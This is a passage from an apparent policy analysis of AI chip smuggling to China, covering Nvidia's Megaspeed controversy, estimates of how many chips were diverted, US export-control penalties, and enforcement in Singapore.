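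Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that the earlier sentence is about what Megaspeed did, while the later one is only about what Huang believed. The later sentence could still be true if investigators find diversion. It is also closer to the legal question of what Nvidia knew, although many of its employees may have known more than Huang did.

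He also left out a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export-control and national-security laws. The omission may mean less than it seems to, since he maintained at the hearing that the company had complied (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang acknowledged smuggling in general, telling the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who had attended the House interview, said that Huang had already accepted there that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. According to McGuire, Huang testified that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Nvidia may have believed what it said when it earlier dismissed such reports as "tall tales", but after the Thai order of early 2024 it knew at least that people were trying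 to smuggle its chips.

For the same reason, one line in Huang's Senate statement is hard to accept as a description of the whole company. He wrote that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently", and that he and the company now saw more clearly the methods China and others might use. The method in the Thai case was a buyer in a third country that misrepresented itself. Perhaps the compliance staff understood this method and the chief executive did not, which would be a weakness in the company's controls.

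Lawmakers drew harsher conclusions. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security risks and complained that Huang had repeatedly said he did not know or could not recall. "Willful blindness" resembles part of the legal definition of knowledge, but Mast was giving an opinion, not applying the legal test. He also said that Huang's account did not match that of Nvidia's general counsel, whom the committees questioned on 2 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. Huang insisted that his statements had been "truthful", according to *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026).

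Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire says Huang's answers were evasive. Nvidia might need its server makers' records to give a complete figure. But 19 months earlier, investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales, so it should at least have been able to give an estimate. According to Hendrix's transcript, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document on the matter.

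### Would Nvidia's new measures have helped?

Nvidia announced most of its new compliance measures in the second half of November 2026. On November 17 its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, with three directors and outside experts, that meets at least four times a year. Nvidia says its trade compliance team now reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

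This reporting line is the change that best fits the facts of the case. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, which gave him a conflict of interest over how strictly Nvidia treated her company. He resigned in mid-November after acknowledging the relationship, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Investigators have published no finding that he intervened in Megaspeed's favour. But a compliance team that answers only to the chief executive is badly placed to question a customer he is close to, even if he never mentions the customer. The new committee lets the team go to directors instead. It would have helped less in November 2023 if nobody below it had thought Megaspeed worth reporting, and directors who meet quarterly will not review every new cloud partner.

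Nvidia took further measures on 30 November. It created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the board, and was still considering outside candidates. It also appointed a vice president for global intelligence to lead a team with government experience. Someone in either post could have asked in 2023 who owned Megaspeed's new holding company, and an intelligence team should be good at recognising a name like 7Road. Whether they would have stopped the certification depends on whether they could overrule the sales staff.

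Nvidia will also require "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It would have been the most useful measure against physical diversion if it covered servers Megaspeed had bought from other firms, but it could not have revealed whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Nvidia also said it would "continue" verifying shipments at customers' sites, so this measure is not new. Nvidia's earlier checks of this kind did not settle the doubts about Megaspeed.

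Nvidia is also applying November's remote-access rule worldwide. A similar rule in 2024 would have changed a great deal, because Alibaba's contracts were far above the threshold at which a seller that knows of them needs a licence. But this improvement comes from BIS, whose rule Nvidia has to follow anyway.

A simpler measure would probably have done more than any of these. Nvidia could have refused to certify a new cloud company until it had traced the company's owners and the source of its money, and could have required its server makers to apply the same condition before supplying anyone with Nvidia chips. In November 2023, that would have meant a few weeks' delay for a customer that had no business yet. By June 2025, refusing Megaspeed meant giving up billions of dollars in orders, which other sellers were ready to fill.

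## How much is diverted and how much is detected

Nobody has published a count of the AI chips diverted to China. McGuire considers that count the most important thing the December 2026 hearings could have produced but did not. Researchers have had to estimate it instead, and their estimates matter to a supplier's incentives because the chance that the authorities trace a diversion (*p* in the earlier calculation) depends on how much goes untraced.

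### The estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, but they thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

One Monte Carlo simulation of chip diversion repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the results. It covers two routes. In the first, vendors in China buy modest quantities of chips through shell companies. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large quantities and send some of them on.

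The inputs for the first route show why the range is so wide. Journalists had found about 70 sellers advertising controlled chips online, and the model uses a range of 38 to 150. It assumes each seller moves between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Seventy sellers would move about 14,000 chips a year at the lower rate and 840,000 at the higher one.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single chips. If every seller had held that much, the total would have been about 100,000 chips. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but they don't reliably indicate its size, because sellers can exaggerate, advertise the same stock twice or offer counterfeits, and the largest deals probably never appear on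 a public website.

The paper also treats Nvidia's high revenue from Singapore as a sign of diversion, but that figure reflected billing addresses.

### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months (also run by Ars Technica as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, 2025). The chips passed through Southeast Asian ports, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. One Chinese reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

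*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, converts the billion dollars into about 24,000 chips, just over half of them B200s. Reporters investigating this market rely on interviews, sales contracts and photographs of chips in China. This evidence is better than an indictment at showing that chips arrived, but it seldom shows which supplier sold them.

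Multiplying the three-month figure by four would not give a reliable annual total, because those months followed the new licence requirement for the H20, when Chinese buyers had lost their main legal source of Nvidia chips. The billion is also the amount buyers in China paid, at prices that can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's.

### The estimate through 2025

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2023, and a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The median estimate for the actual number of chips smuggled is about 466,000.

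Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging simulated results from two methods, giving more weight to the first. The first method starts with cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second method, like the CNAS model, multiplies the number of vendors in China by their sales, and gives 700,000.

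Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. Epoch AI lists 141,000 for Super Micro, assuming that everything Company-1 bought went to China, and 111,000 for Megaspeed, which has not been charged. The simulation allows for smaller amounts in both cases, including none for Megaspeed.

The allowance for undiscovered cases matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion has been discovered, with a lower bound of 10% and an upper bound somewhere between 60% and 80%. It has no direct evidence for this figure, which it based partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because a chip smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals. That is reasonable, though a closed shell company leaves fewer records than a taxpayer does.

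Other published estimates add little independent confirmation. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that about 452,000 H100-equivalents were diverted in 2024 and 2025, but he started from the CNAS figure for 2024. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips over the same two years but adds no new evidence.

A larger claim appeared in November 2026. The Information reported that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China (cited in Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That would be about half of Epoch AI's chip total. The report is based on two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips are also among Megaspeed's purchases.

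### Tenders and trade statistics

Public records show much smaller numbers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade records of 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

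These records name the product, so they are strong evidence about those sales. But Kondi could count only chips explicitly mentioned in a document, so she would miss a server that a smuggler labeled "computer parts". She says her findings almost certainly understate the total.

National trade statistics have the opposite weakness, since they cover large volumes but don't identify the chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler would have a reason to create such a gap. Malaysian officials might stop the goods, so the smuggler would want to hide them when they leave Malaysia. The importer can declare them honestly in China, which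 does not forbid the sale of chips that the US controls.

Still, two customs services can record the same goods differently even when no one has broken the law, for instance if the goods pass through Hong Kong or the two countries classify them under different headings. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips.

A surge in exports to one country is weaker evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier. But Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and the export figures don't distinguish servers meant for those data centres from servers that soon left the country.

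| Source | Period | Estimate or finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Vendors, reported deals and front companies |
| *Financial Times* | Three months to July 2025 | At least $1bn at resale prices | Reporting on the Chinese market |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips (211,000 to 1.1 million) | Alleged cases and Chinese vendors |
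| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | A gap of about $3.2bn | Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics |
| Kondi | 2023–2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4m | Trade records that name the chips |

### Chips sold and chips located

Auditors can also look for diversion by comparing the chips a company bought with the chips it can show them. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

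Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company counted every one. Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in the additional warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A chip that an auditor cannot find may be in a warehouse, on a ship or in Shenzhen, so the gap of 50,000 was a reason to investigate but a weak estimate of how many chips were diverted. Epoch AI published its figures before Nvidia announced the later count. If that count was right, the total for known cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

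Comparing the power that servers need with the data-centre capacity of the buyer's country is a rougher test, but it needs no access to the buyer's premises. Company-1 in the Super Micro case was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Grunewald calculates that the servers it bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A supplier could have made the same comparison before shipping.

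### Rented chips are a separate quantity

These estimates all exclude chips that Chinese companies lawfully rented abroad, so the 86,000 chips Nvidia found in its first audit of Megaspeed do not count as diverted, even if Alibaba was using all of them. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That combined share is relevant to whether the export controls work, but it does not measure how often suppliers' checks failed.

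Epoch AI's total also omits sales that broke US rules without any chips entering China, such as an unlicensed sale to a disguised Chinese company that kept the chips in Malaysia.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS had about $55 million in 2024 to enforce export controls on all goods, including those bound for Russia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases exceeded that amount. The agency's whole budget in 2025 was $191 million. The Trump administration requested $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year and $450 million for 2027. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think that even $450 million would not be enough, partly because the agency's technology is out of date.

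As of June 2025, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them handled investigations, inspections and outreach to companies for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese law and a US-China agreement restrict what BIS can investigate inside China, so it has to find most diversion before the chips reach China or reconstruct it afterwards.

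BIS has so few officers that it can make only a small number of end-use checks on AI servers. It made one in each of the two largest cases, but it checked Megaspeed about a year after opening its inquiry, and Company-1 seven months after the alleged shipments worth $510 million. Even a well-timed check has limits. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how much a company has received over time but not what should be at a given site today, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory.

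Customs officers in other countries sometimes intercept shipments, but the amounts are small. Malaysian officers seized 72 servers in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another shipment. The two shipments were worth less than $30 million in total.

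### The share that has led to charges

On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice said that the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the second Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The detection rate would be the value of the chips in the charged cases divided by the value of all diverted chips.

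Three of the cases account for nearly all the value. In the Super Micro case, the amount could be the $510 million prosecutors specifically say went to China or the full $2.5 billion Company-1 bought. For Hao Global, prosecutors cite $160 million in actual and attempted exports, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, which fits the roughly $50 million Hsu paid. The Thai orders add nothing, because the buyers received no chips.

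Epoch AI converts Company-1's $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, its median estimate for the total, 466,000 chips, comes to about $14.5 billion.

| | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $0.51bn | $2.50bn |
| Hao Global | $0.05bn | $0.16bn |
| Earthmade | $0.30bn | $0.30bn |
| Total charged | $0.86bn | $2.96bn |
| Share of $14.5bn | 6% | 20% |

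If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, charges have covered between about 6% and 20% of the value of diverted chips. Across Epoch's 90% range, the share could be as low as 3% or as high as 45%.

The calculation is partly circular because Epoch AI's first method assumes that a quarter of diversion has come to light, so dividing known cases by its total will tend to give a figure near a quarter. Its second method, based on vendors in China, does not use that assumption. The Super Micro and Hao Global cases equal between 4% and 20% of the second method's estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, but the second method's estimate has an even wider range.

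The numerator is uncertain too. Most of the charges are unproven. Acquittals would lower the share, and new charges would raise it. If prosecutors charged someone over the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did not find in its first audit, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, the high reading would rise from 20% to 32%. The US count also excludes a case Singapore has brought over servers worth about $390 million.

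The share of diverted value that is detected also differs from the risk of detection on a single order. Super Micro accounts for more than four fifths of the high estimate, and without it the share would be about 3%. Dozens of vendors were selling controlled chips in China in 2024, so many smaller schemes have presumably escaped detection. A supplier that fills one modest order for a diverter probably runs less risk than the average suggests, while one that fills twenty orders for the same customer runs more, because investigators who find one shipment can usually trace the others.

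In the earlier example of a $100 million order, the seller assumed that the authorities would trace one diversion in ten, which now looks reasonable. If they traced one in five, the expected cost of shipping would rise from $1.8 million to $3.6 million, while refusing the order would still cost $60 million. On these figures, detection alone would not deter a seller with a chip designer's profit margins, despite Nvidia's statements about the rigour of enforcement.

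### How long detection takes

Charges also come late. In the first California case, prosecutors filed charges 34 months after the earliest alleged exports. Lui was arrested at least 21 months after the last of Earthmade's alleged purchases. Two other cases moved faster. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants ten months after the $510 million of servers allegedly left for China, and Hsu pleaded guilty a year after he began buying. The Megaspeed investigation is now about two years old and has not yet led to charges.

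These intervals probably understate the usual delay, since the list excludes the slowest investigations, which have not yet produced charges. If charges over a server diverted in November 2025 take as long as they did after the first exports in the California case, prosecutors will file them in September 2028.

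## What diversion has cost suppliers

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 for each violation of the export rules, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed amount dates from January 2025. It normally rises with inflation every year, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the government made no adjustment for 2026.

For AI servers, the limit on the civil fine is twice the value, because this exceeds the fixed amount even for a single server. A server with eight chips at about $31,000 each is worth roughly $250,000. The civil fine on the $100 million order in the earlier example could therefore reach about $200 million. The total loss of $300 million assumed there equals the maximum fine plus $100 million in other losses.

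David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February that these penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) compares the fixed amount with the roughly $1.2 million per transaction that the law on arms exports allows. Matching that figure would do little to deter AI chip diversion, because it would raise the maximum penalty only for shipments worth less than $600,000.

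Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. A company can pay much more, because a general federal statute also allows a fine of twice the gain or loss from the offence. Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a single conspiracy charge and agreed to a criminal fine of about $73 million, on top of $45 million in forfeitures.

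BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company then cannot take part in any transaction covered by the export rules, and nobody else may take part in an export transaction with it. BIS can issue a renewable temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company. After certain criminal convictions, it can deny privileges for up to ten years.

For a large supplier, a denial order would be far worse than any fine. It is hard to imagine BIS imposing one on Nvidia, since that would also cut off American allies and much of the AI industry. BIS issued 29 denial orders after convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In its settlements with two large companies, the disk-drive maker Seagate and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, BIS suspended the denial order, so both could keep exporting as long as they followed the terms.

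### The companies that paid

Seagate's $300 million fine is still the largest that BIS has imposed without a parallel criminal case. Between August 2020 and September 2021, the company sold Huawei 7.4 million hard drives worth $1.1 billion without the licence it needed. It had announced that it would continue to supply Huawei, and its only two competitors had stopped. BIS (2023) estimated that the fine was more than twice the net profit on the sales. The legal maximum would have been about $2.2 billion. BIS also gave Seagate five years to pay, in quarterly instalments of $15 million, according to TechYes' *Seagate fined 300 million huawei hdd storage trade restrictions*.

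Cadence sold design tools to a Chinese military university on the Entity List through an alias, Central South CAD Center. BIS (2025) valued the sales at $45.3 million and imposed a civil penalty of $95 million. After the two agencies credited each other's penalties, Cadence paid more than $140 million in total, about three times the value of the sales.

Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the real customer from the company's compliance team. According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the customer's alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Employees involved in the sales earned commissions for meeting their quotas. Cadence was still held liable for their conduct, which gives a board good reason to worry about how the company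 pays its sales staff. But the illegal sales began in 2015, and many of the employees who earned those commissions had probably left by the time the company pleaded guilty ten years later.

Applied Materials sold ion implanters, machines used in making chips, to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. After BIS imposed a licence requirement for SMIC, the company shipped partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, finished them there and sent them on to China. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) says the company sped up this plan because it feared losing business to foreign competitors while it waited for licences. Applied Materials (2026) blames its own "misunderstanding" of the rules. The goods were worth $126 million. The fine was $252 million, the legal maximum and about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*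 describes a maximum fine as uncommon in a settlement.

The table adds three smaller cases from 2026.

| Company | Forbidden transfer | Value of goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Its own sales to Huawei | $1,105m | $300m | 27% |
| Cadence (2025) | Its own sales to a military university under an alias | $45.3m | $95m civil, over $140m in total | 210% civil, 310% in total |
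| Exyte (January 2026) | Distributors' deliveries to SMIC | $2.85m | $1.5m | 53% |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Its own sales to SMIC through Korea | $126m | $252m | 200% |
| A Californian manufacturer (April 2026) | Its sales to two listed firms through distributors | $0.4m | $1.7m, suspended | 425% |
| Bosch (June 2026) | Its own sales to Huawei | $72.4m | $36.2m | 50% |

The Californian manufacturer sold brushes used in chipmaking. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) lists 18 violations. The fixed maximum applies to each one, so BIS could have fined the company up to $6.7 million for selling $400,000 of brushes. Because BIS suspended the penalty, the company may pay nothing.

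The effect of these percentages depends on the seller's margin. Seagate's fine of 27% of sales was twice its profit on them, by BIS's estimate. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a fine at the same rate would take a little over a third of its gross profit on the sales, and it would still make money even if BIS caught it every time. Even at the maximum rate of 200%, a seller with Nvidia's margin would expect to lose money only if more than 37% of its illegal orders led to fines. For a reseller with a 10% margin, the threshold would be only 5%, provided it had the money to pay.

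### The discount for self-disclosure

Bosch and Applied Materials both shipped their own goods to listed Chinese companies without a licence, but Bosch paid a quarter as much per dollar of goods. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated. The Justice Department declined to prosecute it, the first time its National Security Division had done so under a new department-wide policy on self-disclosure, according to the department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Bosch had to give up some of its profits, but it paid only about $3.6 million of that, and BIS (2026) reduced its own penalty by the same amount.

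This is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommended, a high penalty with a large reduction for companies that investigate and report, but it may not be enough to make a company confess. Suppose a seller finds it has made an illegal sale that nobody else has noticed. At Bosch's rate, disclosure costs it half the value of the sale for certain. If it stays silent and BIS finds out, it pays up to twice the value. On the fines alone, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above one in four, and charges have probably covered less than a quarter of diverted AI chips. Illegal sales in a company's own books are presumably easier to find than a customer's diversion, and silence also exposes managers to prosecution. So disclosure will often be the sensible choice, but more because managers risk prison than because the fine is reduced.

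Cadence got a smaller reduction, with a criminal fine 20% below the maximum. It had not reported itself, and the Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had not volunteered relevant messages or made some of its Chinese staff available for interviews.

A compliance programme seems to reduce penalties less than self-disclosure does. The Justice Department counted Cadence's improvements to its programme in the company's favour. Applied Materials already had a programme that BIS described as tailored to its risks, and had applied for more than 1,100 licences, but it still paid the maximum penalty. That is reasonable if, as BIS found, management had built the Korean route partly to keep selling without a licence, but it means a company cannot count on its compliance programme to reduce a penalty.

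### No fine yet for a customer's diversion

In nearly all cases in the table, the fined company knew or could easily have known who was getting the goods. BIS and the Justice Department do not appear to have fined any chip designer or server maker over AI chips that a customer diverted. Their joint statement of November 2026 on Megaspeed mentions no corporate fine. Kharon (2026), a firm that sells data on sanctions and trade risk, found that almost all of BIS's chip cases early in the year involved goods sent to SMIC. The nearest precedent for a server maker is Super Micro's $150,000 criminal fine in 2006 over exports to Iran.

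The Exyte case comes closest to making a company pay for someone else's transfer. Exyte, a German firm, was helping to build a chip factory in China for SMIC. Local distributors with no ties to Exyte delivered meters, controllers and other equipment there without a licence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026), BIS fined Exyte for "causing" 13 violations, even though the company had disclosed them and cooperated.

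BIS could use the same theory against a server maker whose distributor supplies a forbidden user. The server maker would be in a much stronger position than Exyte if a customer had deceived it about the end user, because it could say that it did not know the fact that made the transfer illegal. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary knew that the equipment was for SMIC and, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*, had only failed to realise that the deliveries needed a licence.

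The inquiry into TSMC could have tested this. In late 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. The following April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more (*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe*, republished by Claims Journal, 2025). If that figure was the legal maximum, the chips were worth about $500 million.

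The report relied on two unnamed people. It was unclear how or when the matter would end, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025). BIS usually starts such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and gives it 30 days to respond. BIS had taken no official action when Tom's Hardware published *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, and no penalty appears to have followed since.

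Even a fine against TSMC might be weak evidence of what suppliers further down the chain could face. The rule on foreign-made goods for Huawei applies only if the seller has knowledge that Huawei is involved, so under that rule BIS would have to show what TSMC knew. But Sophgo is Chinese, so if the chip was powerful enough to need a licence for any customer in China, TSMC's sale was illegal whoever the chip was for. A server maker's sale to a genuine company in Malaysia would not be illegal on that ground.

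The lack of fines so far is weak evidence that suppliers have nothing to fear. There are only three charged schemes in which the chips allegedly got through and a separate company had supplied them: Super Micro's, Hao Global's and Earthmade's. If the authorities held the seller liable in one traced case in five, as assumed in the earlier example, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no fine in the first three cases. BIS also has time to act. It generally has five years to bring a case, and it wants Congress to extend this to ten, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). BIS could bring a case as late as 2029 against a supplier that sold servers to Megaspeed in early 2024.

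The evidence is consistent with a rate of one in five and with a rate near zero. A supplier that has seen competitors sell to diverters without being fined will probably think the lower rate is more likely.

### The eighteen-fold increase

In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that export penalties had reached "new highs", representing "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". The claim comes from a comparison of two calendar years. BIS's annual report gives penalties of about $324 million for 2025 and about $16 million for 2024. (Those rounded figures imply a factor of 20.)

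2024 was an unusually quiet year for penalties. In 2023, also under President Biden, BIS fined Seagate $300 million, nearly as much as the total of all civil and criminal penalties in 2025. Civil penalties alone came to $108 million in 2025, about a third of Seagate's fine. It is fairer to compare 2025 with an average over several years. According to Newsroom America, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that fines have tripled compared with recent averages.

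Cadence also accounts for much of the 2025 total. It paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. Its share of the $324 million total is at least 43%, or about two thirds if BIS counted the civil and criminal penalties without subtracting the credits.

The pattern is the same in 2026. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the agency had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. Kessler (2026) said that too many companies had previously seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". But the increase in penalties comes mostly from one case, as the Applied Materials fine alone is more than twice the civil total for 2025. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports civil penalties of more than $258 million for the first six and a half months of the fiscal year, all but about $6 million of it from Applied Materials.

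Neither of these companies sold AI chips, and their illegal sales ended before the controls on AI chips began in October 2022. A chip supplier can reasonably conclude that BIS will now punish it harder for its own unlicensed sales, but the totals give it much less reason to expect a fine for a customer's diversion. The number of indictments may be a better guide to the risk of being caught, and it rose much more slowly, from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. Those indictments cover everything BIS investigates, including guns and drones sent to Mexico.

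### What investors do

Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reports that Super Micro lost more than $6 billion in market value on 20 March 2026, the day after a court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The company was not a defendant, but its loss exceeded the maximum civil fine for $2.5 billion in illegal sales, the total value of its sales to Company-1.

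Part of the fall in Super Micro's share price was a correction rather than a punishment. Investors had just learned that the company would probably lose one of its largest customers and that a co-founder might go to prison. The earlier price had been too high because they had counted the sales to Company-1 as ordinary growth. It is also hard to say how much of the loss lasted, because no one can observe what the shares would have been worth without the indictment. The share price has since reflected demand for AI servers as well as the directors' findings in August, Sun's guilty plea and the grand jury's subpoena.

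Suppose, generously, that the whole loss was a penalty and that it grows in proportion to sales, at $2.40 for every dollar. A server maker that ships the $100 million order from the earlier example would then lose $240 million in market value if the authorities traced a diversion, whether or not they held the company liable. If there is a 30% chance that the buyer means to divert the servers and a 10% chance that the authorities would trace the diversion, the expected loss is $7.2 million. The maximum civil fine adds $1.2 million if the authorities hold the seller liable in one traced case in five. The total of $8.4 million is less than the $10 million that a server maker with a 10% margin would give up by refusing. The server maker would refuse the order if it put the chance of diversion at 36%, but a chip designer with a 60% margin would still ship.

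The stock market may therefore deter server makers more than BIS does. But I would not generalise much from this figure, because a single $100 million order would attract less press coverage than a $2.5 billion scheme with a co-founder at its centre.

Investors also penalize a supplier only after the diversion is exposed. While the alleged scheme was running, the sales to Company-1 added to Super Micro's revenue, and investors had no reason to object. A supplier therefore has one more reason not to look too closely at its sales.

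Investors reacted less to Seagate's fine than to the Super Micro indictment. Seagate's shares fell 3.88% during trading the next day, according to Rosen Law Firm, which represents shareholders. Seagate had openly continued to supply Huawei, so the fine revealed less than the indictment did.

Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of what Megaspeed has cost it, because Megaspeed was listed in the second half of November 2026, when Jensen Huang also resigned and returned. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) treats his return as a relief for the company, while export-control concerns continued to weigh on its business in China and Southeast Asia. Investors may have cared more about who ran Nvidia than about where some of its chips had gone. Megaspeed's contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware totaled $13.3 billion over two years, about a ninth of Nvidia's revenue in a single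 quarter.

Shareholders can also sue. In an American securities-fraud case, they generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They could quote statements like Nvidia's past dismissal of chip smuggling as "tall tales", and Senator Warren has already accused Huang of lying to investors. But they would have to show what Nvidia's managers knew at the time, which would be harder if those managers had never looked closely at the company's customers.

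## Enforcement in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Many of the people accused of arranging diversion live outside the United States, so American prosecutors can charge them but often can't arrest them. Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager in Taiwan, has still not appeared in a US court. Whether such people are punished depends on the government where they live. It can prosecute them only under its own law, which doesn't automatically make it an offence to break an American export rule.

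Prosecutors in Singapore have charged buyers with lying to their suppliers. Malaysia now requires its own permit before US-origin AI chips can leave the country, and Taiwanese prosecutors have charged people with illegally exporting servers containing such chips.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that "we do not enforce America's export controls" but that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them, according to the news report *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). The police can step in if a company deceives somebody while getting around the controls.

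Singapore's main case began after an anonymous tip-off. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, allegedly deceived Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought from them. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which would keep its servers and lease them out. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. The authorities said the servers most likely contained items under US export control.

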